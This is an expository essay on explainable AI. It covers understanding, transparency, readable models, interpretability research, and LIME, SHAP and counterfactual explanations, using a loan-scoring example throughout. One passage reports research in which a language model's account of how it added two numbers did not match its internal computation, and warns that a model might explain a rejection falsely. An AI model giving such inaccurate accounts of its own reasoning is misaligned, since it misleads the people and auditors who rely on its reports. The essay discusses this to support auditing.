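In practice, the account by Buschmeier and colleagues leads to tests similar to those of Speith and colleagues, because it accepts that comprehension can be observed only through what people can do, such as summarising a text or answering a question about it. Its labels are less definite than the six clusters, since what counts as "deep" depends on the subject and the goal. If a bank's contract required applicants to have "deep comprehension", nobody would know what to check. The division is most useful for describing people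 who have one type of understanding and lack the other.

### Understanding as a model that predicts

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) holds that understanding consists in how a person's mind is organised. Competence is a matter of behaviour, and abilities are signs of understanding rather than what constitutes it. On this view, a person understands a subject if she has a mental model of it, an internal representation that captures how its parts depend on one another. The model lets her predict new cases. It also lets her compress what she knows into a shorter description, because she need not separately remember what she can predict.

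The main example is Johannes Kepler, who condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical records into three laws. A stenographer who copied the records in shorthand would also have shortened them, but would have learned nothing about the planets. So compression alone does not show that someone understands a subject, because she may have found patterns only in the notation, as the stenographer did.

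Queloz and Beckmann express this idea with a formula from information theory. Let L(M) be the length of a model in bits, and L(D|M) the length of whatever one must add to the model to recover the data. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of the data without a model. A good model is short and leaves little to add.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that a doctor's or pilot's mental model matters even if what people want is competence, because a record of past performance takes a long time to collect and mostly covers routine cases. A few probing questions can reveal more. They suggest looking for concise explanations, accurate predictions, success on hard cases and sensible answers to "what if" questions, most of which resemble the abilities in the pyramid. They also suggest looking at people's mistakes. If the refused applicant always predicts a score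 that is too high by the number of credit lines, she has probably grasped the rest of the rule. Someone whose mistakes follow no pattern is more likely to be guessing.

On this account, a mental model need not be in words. A chess grandmaster may see at once which side has the better position without being able to explain how. But people have to convince others of their competence and pass on what they know, and Queloz and Beckmann think this pushes human understanding towards simple principles. Training a neural network only for accuracy doesn't create this pressure, so they expect such a network to predict well but be hard to follow.

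### A broker with a lucky rule

Suppose a loan broker believes that the lender approves people who live north of the river and refuses those who live south of it. All of her 200 clients so far have had one credit line and no missed payments, so they needed an income of €25,000 to reach 4 points. By chance, all the clients north of the river earned at least that much and all those south of it earned less. The broker has therefore predicted every decision correctly, even though the lender's rule doesn't consider where people live.

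If a good record is enough, the broker can predict the system and therefore understands something about it. Speith and colleagues reply that lucky guessing is not predicting, and that a careful test would include a range of counterfactual cases. She would soon fail such a test. If asked how a missed payment would affect a northern client on €30,000, she would say that nothing would change, but the client's score would fall from 5 to 2.

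The lender's rule also comes out ahead under the compression formula, but only after new clients arrive. Suppose the river rule takes 30 bits to write down and the lender's rule takes 100. Both fit the first 200 decisions perfectly, so the river rule gives the shorter description. Among the next 200 clients, who are more varied, the river rule gets 20 wrong. Correcting it means listing those 20 clients, and naming one client out of 200 takes about 8 bits. That adds 160 bits, for a total of 190, while the lender's rule still needs only 100. Queloz and Beckmann make the same point more generally, arguing that people have to learn from past data but want a model that works for future data, and that a superficial correlation can help with past data while being useless for future data.

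The reply to the lucky broker seems right, but it brings the two accounts closer together. If having an ability means that a person would also succeed in untried cases, a list of correct answers is only evidence of that ability. Something about the person must explain why she would keep succeeding, and a mental model is a good candidate. The abilities view is still more practical, since a tester can question the broker but cannot inspect her mental model.

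Tests should also show how far a person's understanding extends. Another broker might believe that the lender approves anyone who earns €25,000 or more. She would be right about the same 200 clients, and partly for the right reason, because income matters and €25,000 is the correct threshold for people with one credit line and no missed payments. It would be a mistake to class her with the first broker, or to rely on her when a client has missed a payment.

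A harder case is a client who gets every counterfactual right by typing each question into the lender's online calculator and reading out the answer. Speith and colleagues mention people who leave understanding to a reliable tool and merely repeat its output, and they doubt that repeating an explanation counts as explaining. But the client might use the calculator to discover that her missed payment made the difference, and then she would have learned what she needed to know. Whether to test her without the calculator depends on whether she will have it when she needs it. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, sensibly include the help people may use among the things to settle before setting a requirement for understanding.

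### Applicants who understand but cannot act

The second applicant, whom the lender refused because of his low income, may understand that he needs to earn €20,000 but be unable to find a better-paid job. The first applicant may know that the missed payment is an error but write too poorly to complain about it. Neither applicant's problem is a lack of understanding. Krishnan objects to ability-based accounts along these lines, arguing that abilities are more plausibly a consequence of interpretability than what constitutes it.

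Speith and colleagues grant that someone might understand a system without having the abilities they describe, since explaining takes language and intervening usually takes some physical capacity. They answer that the ability itself often matters for the purpose at hand. If the applicant cannot write a complaint, her record will stay wrong however well she understands it.

Still, a lender that looked only at the final action could easily misread the result. If only three in ten applicants with a false entry in their files get it corrected, the letter might be unclear, the complaint form might be too difficult, or people might have decided that complaining is hopeless. Buschmeier and colleagues discuss "inert knowledge", which a person has but does not use, because she lacks the motivation or does not see that it applies to her situation. Applicants who understood the letter but did not get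 the entry corrected would need a different remedy from those who misread it.

The lender can separate these problems by testing one step at a time. It can ask applicants to point to the false entry, say whether correcting it would change the decision, and then get it corrected. An applicant who manages the first two steps but fails at the third has understood the letter, but needs a simpler form or help filling it in.

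### A specification for the loan system

A demand that people "sufficiently understand" a system, as Speith and colleagues complain about a draft of the European AI Act, does not say who must understand what. Zhu and colleagues propose that developers settle this in advance, along with the reason for the requirement, the depth of understanding it calls for and the evidence that would show people have it. For the loan system, such a specification might look like this:

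| Person | What they must understand | Purpose | Ability that would show it | Information that could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Which entries kept her below 4 points, and what would have changed the decision | To correct an error, or decide whether to apply again | Assessing her own file and intervening on it | The entries the lender used, the points for each, the threshold, and where to send a correction |
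| Loan officer | What the score means and when it may be wrong | To handle cases sensibly and answer applicants' questions | Recognising and assessing results, and explaining them | A guide to the inputs and the score, with examples of typical errors |
| Developer | How the data, weights and threshold produce decisions | To find and repair faults | Explaining failures and intervening on the model | The code, weights and training data, and records of past errors |
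| Auditor | How the system treats different groups, and whether this is likely to last | To judge whether it meets a legal or moral standard | Assessing and predicting results across all applicants | Decisions and repayment records for many people, permission to submit test cases, and notice of changes |

A framework by Yishan Zhou and David Danks, described in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), supports parts of this division. Under this framework, people affected by a system mainly need to know how changing their inputs would change the output. Users need to know what the system can and cannot do, and engineers need to know the causal processes inside it.

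A test for the applicant should check whether she can tell important errors from unimportant ones. Suppose testers give volunteers a copy of her file in which both the missed payment and the credit line are false. A volunteer who understands the letter will say that the missed payment decided the outcome, because removing the credit line alone would only raise the score to 3. The applicant must also know what to do next. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) matches types of information with the actions people take in response, which include correcting data, asking for support and consulting someone else about a decision. If the letter gives no address for corrections, she might pass a test of assessing the decision and still be unable to intervene.

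The loan officer needs to know enough to suspect a strange result. If a colleague types the applicant's income as 30,000 instead of 3, the system will give her a score of 59,996 and approve the loan. An officer who only recognises high scores as good will send out the contract. To check that he can explain decisions, testers could ask him a question that is not in his guide, such as whether closing the credit line would have been enough. An officer who has memorised a standard explanation may be unable to answer.

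The developer has to foresee how a repair will affect other applicants. Cutting the penalty for missed payments to one point would let the first applicant through. It would also let through someone who earns €30,000, has no credit lines and has missed two payments, because their score would rise from 0 to 4. A developer who had not expected this would have changed the system without fully understanding it. If he also has to build a replacement that meets a new standard, he needs to be able to design.

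Testers could give the auditor two copies of the system, one of which secretly takes a point away from people born abroad, and ask her which one does so. This tests whether she can assess the system as it stands. In the hiring example of Speith and colleagues, an auditor must also be able to predict that the system will remain fair, so testers might ask her what she expects to happen when the lender starts accepting applications from another region. She would also benefit from knowing what others have already checked. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that a standard from the engineering body IEEE calls for giving safety certifiers information about how developers verified a system.

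Auditors could borrow from a proposal for people who decide whether to deploy the most capable AI models. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want these decision-makers to show that they can reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise, and to write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests for these capabilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. If an auditor wrote that nobody knows how the loan system treats the self-employed, that could be as useful to a regulator as anything else in the report.

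The rows of the table describe tasks more than people, and anyone who takes on a task needs the understanding that goes with it. For example, an officer in a small firm may also set the threshold, and one of the lender's developers may apply for a loan.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) lists requirements for explainable systems that can serve as a check. The system must be able to produce explanations that help the intended readers understand. These explanations must be correct, suit those readers in form and content, and have a measurable benefit. The system should also be able to adapt the timing and scope of its explanations, and its developers need models of the system, the reader and the circumstances.

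Leue and colleagues adopt the abilities view of understanding and say that a person understands something if and only if she has "one or several" of the relevant abilities. This is too lenient for the loan system, because an applicant who recognises that the lender has refused her, but knows nothing else, would count as understanding it. The specification avoids this by stating which ability each person needs.

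It covers scope, since the applicant receives information about her own case and the auditor about all cases. But it leaves out timing. The officer needs his guide before he sees his first score, and the applicant needs her letter while she can still do something about the decision. Each row should therefore include a deadline.

The requirement of correctness is harder to meet. Leue and colleagues want explanations to follow from provably correct models of the system and its context, but they admit that proving models of the context correct is a problem. The lender can prove that its letter follows from the scoring rule, but not that every applicant's file is true. It is more realistic to require the letter to list the entries behind the score and the source of each, so that the person who knows whether they are true can check them.

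## What does access to a system's inner workings allow people to understand?

A lender could publish everything it has on its scoring system, not just the entries behind a score. How much people would learn depends on what that material includes and who reads it.

### Code, weights, data, documents and instructions

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write. For the loan rule, a few lines multiply three numbers by their weights, add the results and compare the total with 4. An expert can check these lines for mistakes, such as treating a blank income field as zero. But in a machine-learning system, the code contains little of what determines the decisions. The same few hundred lines could run a model that approves nearly everyone or one that approves nobody, depending on the weights.

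An expert who also has the weights can run the model herself on a thousand invented applications, and the lender cannot see what she is testing or treat her test cases differently. The applicant gains less from having the weights. If the model has only three, she can recalculate her score, but if it is a neural network, she would need someone to run it for her, and it would return the same score that the lender gave her.

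People with access to the training data can see what the model learned from. Mittelstadt writes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that an account of the data can cover their source, how people collected and cleaned them, and their quality and gaps. In lending, one gap is hard to avoid, because a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. An expert who sees that the data include no refused applicants has reason to doubt the model's scores for people like them.

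Knowing where the data came from can also show that a real pattern is dangerous to act on. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. The applicant can do little with training data, and most of it is other people's financial records, which the lender should not show her.

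Documentation covers how people designed, tested and governed the system. Mittelstadt reserves the word "transparency" for this. An expert can learn from the documentation which tests the lender ran, and the applicant may learn who is responsible. Mittelstadt adds that a system must record the right evidence as it operates, or nobody can work out an explanation later. If the lender updates its model without keeping the old version, even its developers may be unable to reconstruct how it reached last year's refusals.

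The rules for using a system's output are easy to overlook. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes a system at Portugal's national employment agency that rates unemployed people as being at low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Job counsellors then decide who gets retraining, help with a CV or job-search training. A jobseeker with full access to the model would still not know what a "high risk" rating will lead to. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and that judges are supposed to allow for it themselves, though many may not know this. They could learn it from one sentence in the instructions, without seeing the model's weights. For the loan applicant, the threshold of 4 is probably the most useful thing the lender could publish, because she could see from it how far short she fell.

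### From three weights to five thousand

Lipton's strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model, and requires that people understand how the procedure behaves and can predict that it will work.

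The loan formula passes all three tests. Anyone can do the sum. Each part has a plain meaning; the weight of −3, for example, means that a missed payment lowers the score by 3 points. And if a computer found the weights, it used a training procedure that mathematicians can prove leads to a single best solution for a linear model. An auditor with the lender's data could therefore repeat the training and expect to get 2, −3 and −1. If she got −2 for missed payments, she would know that somebody had changed the weight or that the lender had given her different data.

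Even a weight with a plain meaning can mislead. Lipton notes that a model of flu risk may link vaccination to more or less flu, depending on whether it includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. If old people get vaccinated and fall ill more often, a model that lacks their age will partly treat vaccination as a sign of old age. Similarly, the −1 for a credit line might shrink to zero if the lender added total debt to the formula. The weight correctly describes what the rule does with a credit line, but it does not show that credit lines cause people to default.

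Now suppose the lender switches to a linear model with 5,000 features, drawn from every transaction in the applicant's bank account, and publishes all the weights. At five seconds per feature, checking one score by hand would take about seven hours. The applicant again scores 2 and needs 4, but each feature now adds or subtracts at most 0.01. Changing one entry could raise her score by no more than 0.02, so at least a hundred entries would have to change for her to get the loan. She can look up any weight, and an auditor can still repeat the training. But nobody can keep the whole calculation in mind, and no short list of entries explains the refusal as the missed payment did.

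Even when a model has too many parts to read in full, a person can sometimes check how it reached a single decision. A decision tree reaches its result through a series of yes-or-no questions, and Lipton observes that the tree can grow much faster than the path through it. A tree with a million possible endings may need only twenty questions to reach one of them, so an applicant could check her own twenty answers even though no auditor could read the whole tree.

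Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, sort types of model by Lipton's levels. They place decision trees under simulatability, linear models under decomposability, and nearest-neighbour methods under algorithmic transparency. A nearest-neighbour method finds the past applicants who most resemble the new one and predicts that she will do as they did. This procedure is easy to grasp, but there are no weights to read, and checking a single decision may mean comparing the applicant with every past applicant in the table. Sorting models by type also ignores their size. Lipton himself concludes that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable, because any of them can grow too large to follow.

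### Models short enough to read

If access to a large model explains so little, the lender could use a small one. Rudin's main argument for doing so is that explanations of a black box must sometimes be wrong, but she also has practical reasons, including that longer forms contain more mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error is about 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) for the 130 entries that COMPAS requires, and about 3% for the three in the loan rule.

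People can also correct a model they can read. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could discuss the simple models with her team, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data. Fixing these faults improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

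Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models so often predict as well as complex ones. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to mean that many different models may fit the same data about equally well. If two borrowers have identical files and one later loses her job, no model can tell them apart. When such cases are common, even the best model makes many mistakes, and many others do nearly as well. Rudin argues that some of these models are likely to be simple. This holds only if the outcomes are noisy enough and simple functions can approximate the complex ones. A lender therefore has good reason to look for a readable model, but may not find one.

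Rudin calls a model "simple" if it is short enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes more than linear models. In a linear model, each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A generalised additive model (GAM) can represent this because it replaces each weight with a curve and adds up the results. In a GAM for loans, the first missed payment might take three points off the score and the second only one. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets that, like the lender's, fit in a table. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

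More recent results from lending are less favourable. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. They measured how likely each method was to give a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so that guessing would score 0.5:

| Method | Type | Average score |
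|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Linear model, long a standard in lending | 0.715 |
| CatBoost | Combination of many decision trees | 0.750 |
| TabPFN-3 | Large neural network for tables | 0.764 |

TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on every dataset, putting about 49 more of every thousand pairs of borrowers in the right order. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had not made a dent in many noisy problems "because they can't", which now looks too strong for loan defaults. The difference in accuracy matters to applicants as well as to the lender, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid.

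However, Rudin herself often considers models like plain logistic regression too simple, and Baesens and colleagues did not test GAMs or short decision trees. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing the best readable model. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A lender that noticed this error could correct for it.

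A sensible lender would build several readable models and measure the loss on its own data, rather than expect one type to perform best everywhere. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking of the methods on the 79 that involved sorting cases into two classes, as a lender does. Methods designed to keep models short took much longer to train, but the extra time is reasonable for a model that decides thousands of applications.

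The lender also has to examine the particular model it builds, because a model of a readable type can still be hard to read. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) shows that the curves in modern GAMs can be so jagged, and the plots so numerous, that a practitioner cannot compare them with what is known about the subject. Koike instead builds the model from a few pieces, each a single smooth hill or valley over two features. On passenger records from the Titanic, a model with three pieces raises the predicted chance of survival for first-class women, lowers it for older passengers in third class, and raises it slightly for women without a husband or siblings aboard. A historian could check each of these claims. With 15 pieces, Koike's models predicted about as well as standard GAMs. Adding pieces generally improved accuracy, so the user has to decide how many plots are worth inspecting. Koike did not test whether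 people understand the plots, which would require experiments with real readers.

### Text and images

The case for short models depends on features that mean something by themselves, such as income. A single pixel has no such meaning, and the meaning of a word may depend on the rest of the sentence. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs remain competitive on tabular data but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language. She attributes this to the lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair and a complex model can keep getting closer to the right answer.

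*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, is more optimistic. It argues that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer vision benchmarks, so nobody should assume that a task needs a black box. But "interpretable" means less here than it does for a list of three rules. Developers can build some readable structure into an image model, but nobody could work through its calculations by hand. The objection therefore applies to short models, but not to every attempt to make an image model clearer. The objection also affects automated decisions, because a hospital may use scans and an employer may use a language model to read applications.

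### Looking inside a neural network

When no readable model is available, researchers can try to work out what a trained network does internally. One of the clearest results on a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose components each correspond to a recognisable idea, and traced which components influenced which others in producing an answer. Then they suppressed or strengthened those components in the original model to see whether its answers changed as expected.

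In one example, researchers traced how a language model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the total while another computed the last digit, 5. But when they asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. If an employer asked a language model why it had rejected a candidate, the answer might also be a plausible account that doesn't match the actual computation. An auditor could sometimes detect the mismatch with this kind of tracing.

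She could not yet rely on it. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the stand-in reproduces only part of what the model computes. Their prompts were also mostly short, while an application may run to several pages. Networks for tables are not much better understood. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), presented as the first analysis of the internals of TabPFN models, found interpretable structure in the numbers that pass from layer to layer. It also reports that understanding of how such models carry out their calculations is still very limited.

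An auditor who looks inside a network that scores applications must distinguish the information it contains from the information it uses. She might find that an applicant's birthplace can be read from the numbers in some layer. That would not show that birthplace affects the score, so she would have to alter those numbers and see whether the score changed. If she found no trace of birthplace, she might have looked in the wrong part of the network. For now, submitting pairs of applications that differ only in birthplace is a simpler way to test for discrimination. Internal methods are more useful for finding out why scores differ, or for suggesting problems that nobody had thought to test for.

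The applicant would gain little even from a perfect trace, since it could not reveal the billing error.

### Opacity that does not come from complexity

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS is secret, and since three rules predict equally well, complexity is a poor reason to keep using it. Rudin thinks the real obstacle is commercial, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could use a simple public rule instead. Better explanation methods will not remove that obstacle. Somebody has to make the company disclose its formula or persuade its customers to stop buying, and in court the company may claim the formula is a trade secret.

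Sometimes the model is public but the reader lacks the training to use it. Lipton reports that FICO, which produces credit scores in the United States, trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Few borrowers could make sense of the resulting weights. American lenders explain a refusal by choosing reasons from a standard list. Bell and colleagues quote one: "Too many recently opened accounts with balances." Most borrowers can understand that, although it does not tell them how many accounts are too many.

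A decision can also be opaque because several firms contribute to it. Suppose a phone company wrongly records that a loan applicant missed a payment, a credit bureau passes the record on, a software firm supplies the model, and the lender sets the threshold. Even if all four published everything they have, the applicant would still need to work out which of them to complain to.

Models like TabPFN-3 make this harder. Their developers train them in advance, usually on artificial tables, and a lender then feeds in its records of past borrowers along with each new application. This doesn't change the weights, so publishing them would reveal nothing about the lender's standards, which depend on the records it supplied. Baesens and colleagues warn that an outside supplier may change the weights or software, which can alter predictions even if the lender changes nothing. They suggest that suppliers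 or regulators could test a widely used model once and share the results, but each lender would still have to check it on its own borrowers. The lender would also need to record which version of the model and which past records it used for each decision.

### Who can use what a lender discloses?

A lender that published its model's 5,000 weights would be hard to accuse of secrecy, but its applicants would be no better informed. Gyevnar and colleagues report a related warning from the legal scholars Edwards and Veale, who fear that a right to explanation may be an illusion. They worry that firms could get away with poor automated decisions as long as the people affected received some explanation, even one they could not use to challenge the result. Edwards and Veale prefer measures that improve the decisions themselves, such as assessing a system's impact before anyone uses it.

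Disclosure can also make a model less accurate. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before, which doesn't make them more able to repay. If enough people do this, the ratio stops predicting default. This risk is a reason to choose features that are hard to manipulate, but a weak reason for secrecy, since FICO itself has suggested ways to improve a score.

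The usual reply to the complaint about overload is that individuals don't have to read everything themselves. A regulator can employ statisticians to examine 5,000 weights, and a journalist can report the statisticians' findings. This is largely right, so publishing information can protect applicants even if none of them ever opens it.

But without a system's formula, outsiders may be unable to tell which factors it uses. The news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS without its formula. Bell and colleagues credit ProPublica with revealing that the system was highly discriminatory against black people, while Rudin disputes part of the analysis. ProPublica built its own linear model of the COMPAS scores and found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal record. It inferred that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear. Since race is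 correlated with age and criminal record, a linear model of the scores could give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it. With the formula, anyone could have checked whether race was an input. Judging whether the scores were fair to black defendants would also require data on what happened to the people COMPAS scored.

Regulators and journalists look for faults that affect many people. They might discover that the lender's rule is unfair to everyone born abroad, or that it counts certain late payments twice. They are unlikely to find one applicant's billing error, because an incorrect 1 in the lender's records looks the same as a correct 1.

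## How are individual outcomes explained, and how far do the explanations hold?

The applicant could spot the billing error herself, but only if the lender explains why it refused her. If the lender's model is too complex to read, the lender needs a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation, which is one worked out after the model has produced a score. In the best-known methods, a program changes entries in the applicant's file, runs the model again and compares the scores, so nobody has to understand the model's internals.

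The loan rule is simple enough to show what such methods get right. Take as a reference an applicant who earns €40,000 and has no missed payments and one credit line. He scores 8 − 0 − 1 = 7, five points more than the refused applicant. Now imagine that the lender changes the rule so that missed payments count only when income is below €40,000. These are the scores under both rules for people with one credit line:

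| Income | Missed payments | Original rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 (reference applicant) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| €30,000 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| €40,000 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| €30,000 (refused applicant) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two rules differ only in the third row. Under both, the applicant scores 2 and would have reached the threshold of 4 with either the reference applicant's income or his clean record.

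### A simple model of one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single result by building a simple model that only has to be accurate near that case. A program makes many copies of the person's file and changes some entries in each. It runs the black box on every copy, gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original, and finds the simple model whose outputs come closest to the black box's. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and its weights serve as the explanation. In symbols, the program looks for the simple model g that minimises

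Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, z stands for each altered copy, and π(z) is the weight of that copy, which shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the explanation short.

In the loan case, the applicant's file differs from the reference in two entries, so the only possible files are the four in the table. Under the original rule, LIME attributes −2 to her income and −3 to her missed payment. The fit is perfect because the rule is a weighted sum. Under the changed rule, no weighted sum can match all four scores, and the answer depends on how quickly the weights fall as more entries are changed. If a file with one change counts half as much as her real file and a file with two changes counts a quarter as much, LIME gives −4 for income and −2 for the missed payment. If all four files count equally, it gives −3.5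 and −1.5. If the weights fall very steeply, the figures approach −5 and −3.

Each of these is calculated correctly, but for a neighbourhood of a different size, and a developer has to choose the size. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest estimating how well the simple model fits and showing the user the result.

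### Dividing up the gap

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, which divides the gap between an applicant's score and a reference applicant's score among her features. It uses a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. SHAP replaces the reference applicant's entries with hers one at a time and records how much each replacement changes the score. These changes can depend on the order of replacement, so SHAP averages each feature's change over every possible order.

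Under the original rule, the order makes no difference. Her income always lowers the score by 2 points and the missed payment by 3, which together make up the gap of 5. Her credit line contributes 0 because he has one too.

Under the changed rule, the order matters. If her income goes in first, the score falls from 7 to 5, and the missed payment then takes it down to 2. That gives −2 for income and −3 for the missed payment, as before. If the missed payment goes in first, the score stays at 7, because a missed payment doesn't count at an income of €40,000. Her income then takes the score down to 2, so income gets −5 and the missed payment gets 0. The averages are −3.5 for income and −1.5 for the missed payment.

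For any number of features n, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. f(S) is the score of a file that has her values for the features in S and the reference values for all the others. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. A model with 17 features has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 such files, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

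Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of dividing the gap meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the whole gap, and a feature missing from the case must get nothing. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the values of the other features, its share must not fall. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley's rule to an arbitrary one. But the proof doesn't determine which reference to use, and that choice can change the explanation completely. If the reference is someone who earns €60,000, with a clean record and one credit line, the original rule gives −6 for income and −3 for the missed payment, so her income now looks like the main problem. If the reference is someone who has also missed one payment, the missed payment gets 0 and the billing error disappears from the explanation. Developers usually average over many reference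 cases, but someone still has to choose those cases.

The attributions also depend on how the model treats applications that nobody submitted. The two rules give the same result for the applicant and for the reference applicant, and differ only for a person with €40,000 and a missed payment. That difference alone changes whether the missed payment is the applicant's bigger or smaller problem.

Such figures are misleading when read as advice. Suppose the lender uses the changed rule and tells her that the missed payment lowered her score by 1.5 points. She scored 2 and needed 4, so she might conclude that correcting the error would raise her score only to 3.5 and decide not to complain. But correcting it would raise her score to 5. The 1.5 is an average over two orders, one of which starts from an income she doesn't have.

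### The nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed describing what would have had to be different for the person to get another result. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that it would have approved an income of £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for the altered file x′ that minimises

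λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real file, y′ is the score the person wanted and d measures how far apart the two files are. The program increases λ step by step until the altered file comes close enough to the desired score.

Everything then depends on what counts as close. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies:

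d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median distance of people's values from the middle value. The program divides each change by MADₖ, and the resulting distance measure favours explanations that change only a few entries. Suppose MADₖ is €20,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. Then earning €10,000 more is a change of 0.5 and having no missed payment is a change of 1, so the program selects the explanation that the applicant should have earned €40,000. If incomes vary less and their MADₖ is €5,000, the income change becomes 2 and the program selects the missed payment instead. If more than half of applicants have never missed a payment, MADₖ for missed payments is 0 and the division is impossible, so the developer has to choose another scale.

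The search can also return nonsense. If it allows fractions of a missed payment, it might return a third of one for her, which gives exactly 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a network that predicted law students' grades. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but their first search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. With images, the nearest image that changes the result may differ from the original in ways that people can barely see.

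A single counterfactual may mention only something the person can't change, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several. For the refused applicant, the lender could list both the higher income and the clean record. Wachter and colleagues also note that counterfactuals can't rule out discrimination. If the search finds that a different race would have changed the result, the decision depended on race, but race may still have mattered even if the search finds only other changes.

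The methods therefore help to answer different questions:

| Method | Question | Original rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, with the weights ½ and ¼ | How does the score respond to changes near this case? | Income −2, missed payment −3 | Income −4, missed payment −2 |
| SHAP | How much of the gap to the reference applicant goes to each feature? | Income −2, missed payment −3 | Income −3.5, missed payment −1.5 |
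| Counterfactuals | What would have got her the loan? | An income of €40,000, or no missed payment | An income of €40,000, or no missed payment |

An applicant usually wants the answer in the last row of the table. LIME and SHAP may be more useful to a developer who wants to know what a model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that classified messages as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy, and a developer who saw only that figure would have trusted it. LIME showed that the program relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

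### Do the explanations match the model?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computed. One can check a counterfactual by entering the altered file and seeing whether the model approves it. An attribution is harder to check because a black box has no known correct attribution to compare it with. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as whether LIME's simple model reproduces the black box's outputs, or whether a method gives the same answer when repeated.

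Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran both tests on a random forest's predictions for 120 people. The forest, a combination of decision trees, used census data to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. Patel measured LIME's fit with R², which is 1 if LIME's simple model reproduces every output and 0 if it does no better than a constant guess. The median was 0.545, so the typical explanation accounted for little more than half of the variation in the forest's output around that person. With LIME's default settings, which sort numbers into bands, the median was about 0.62. When Patel ran each method again on the same people with a different random sample, LIME's explanations varied about five times as much as SHAP's.

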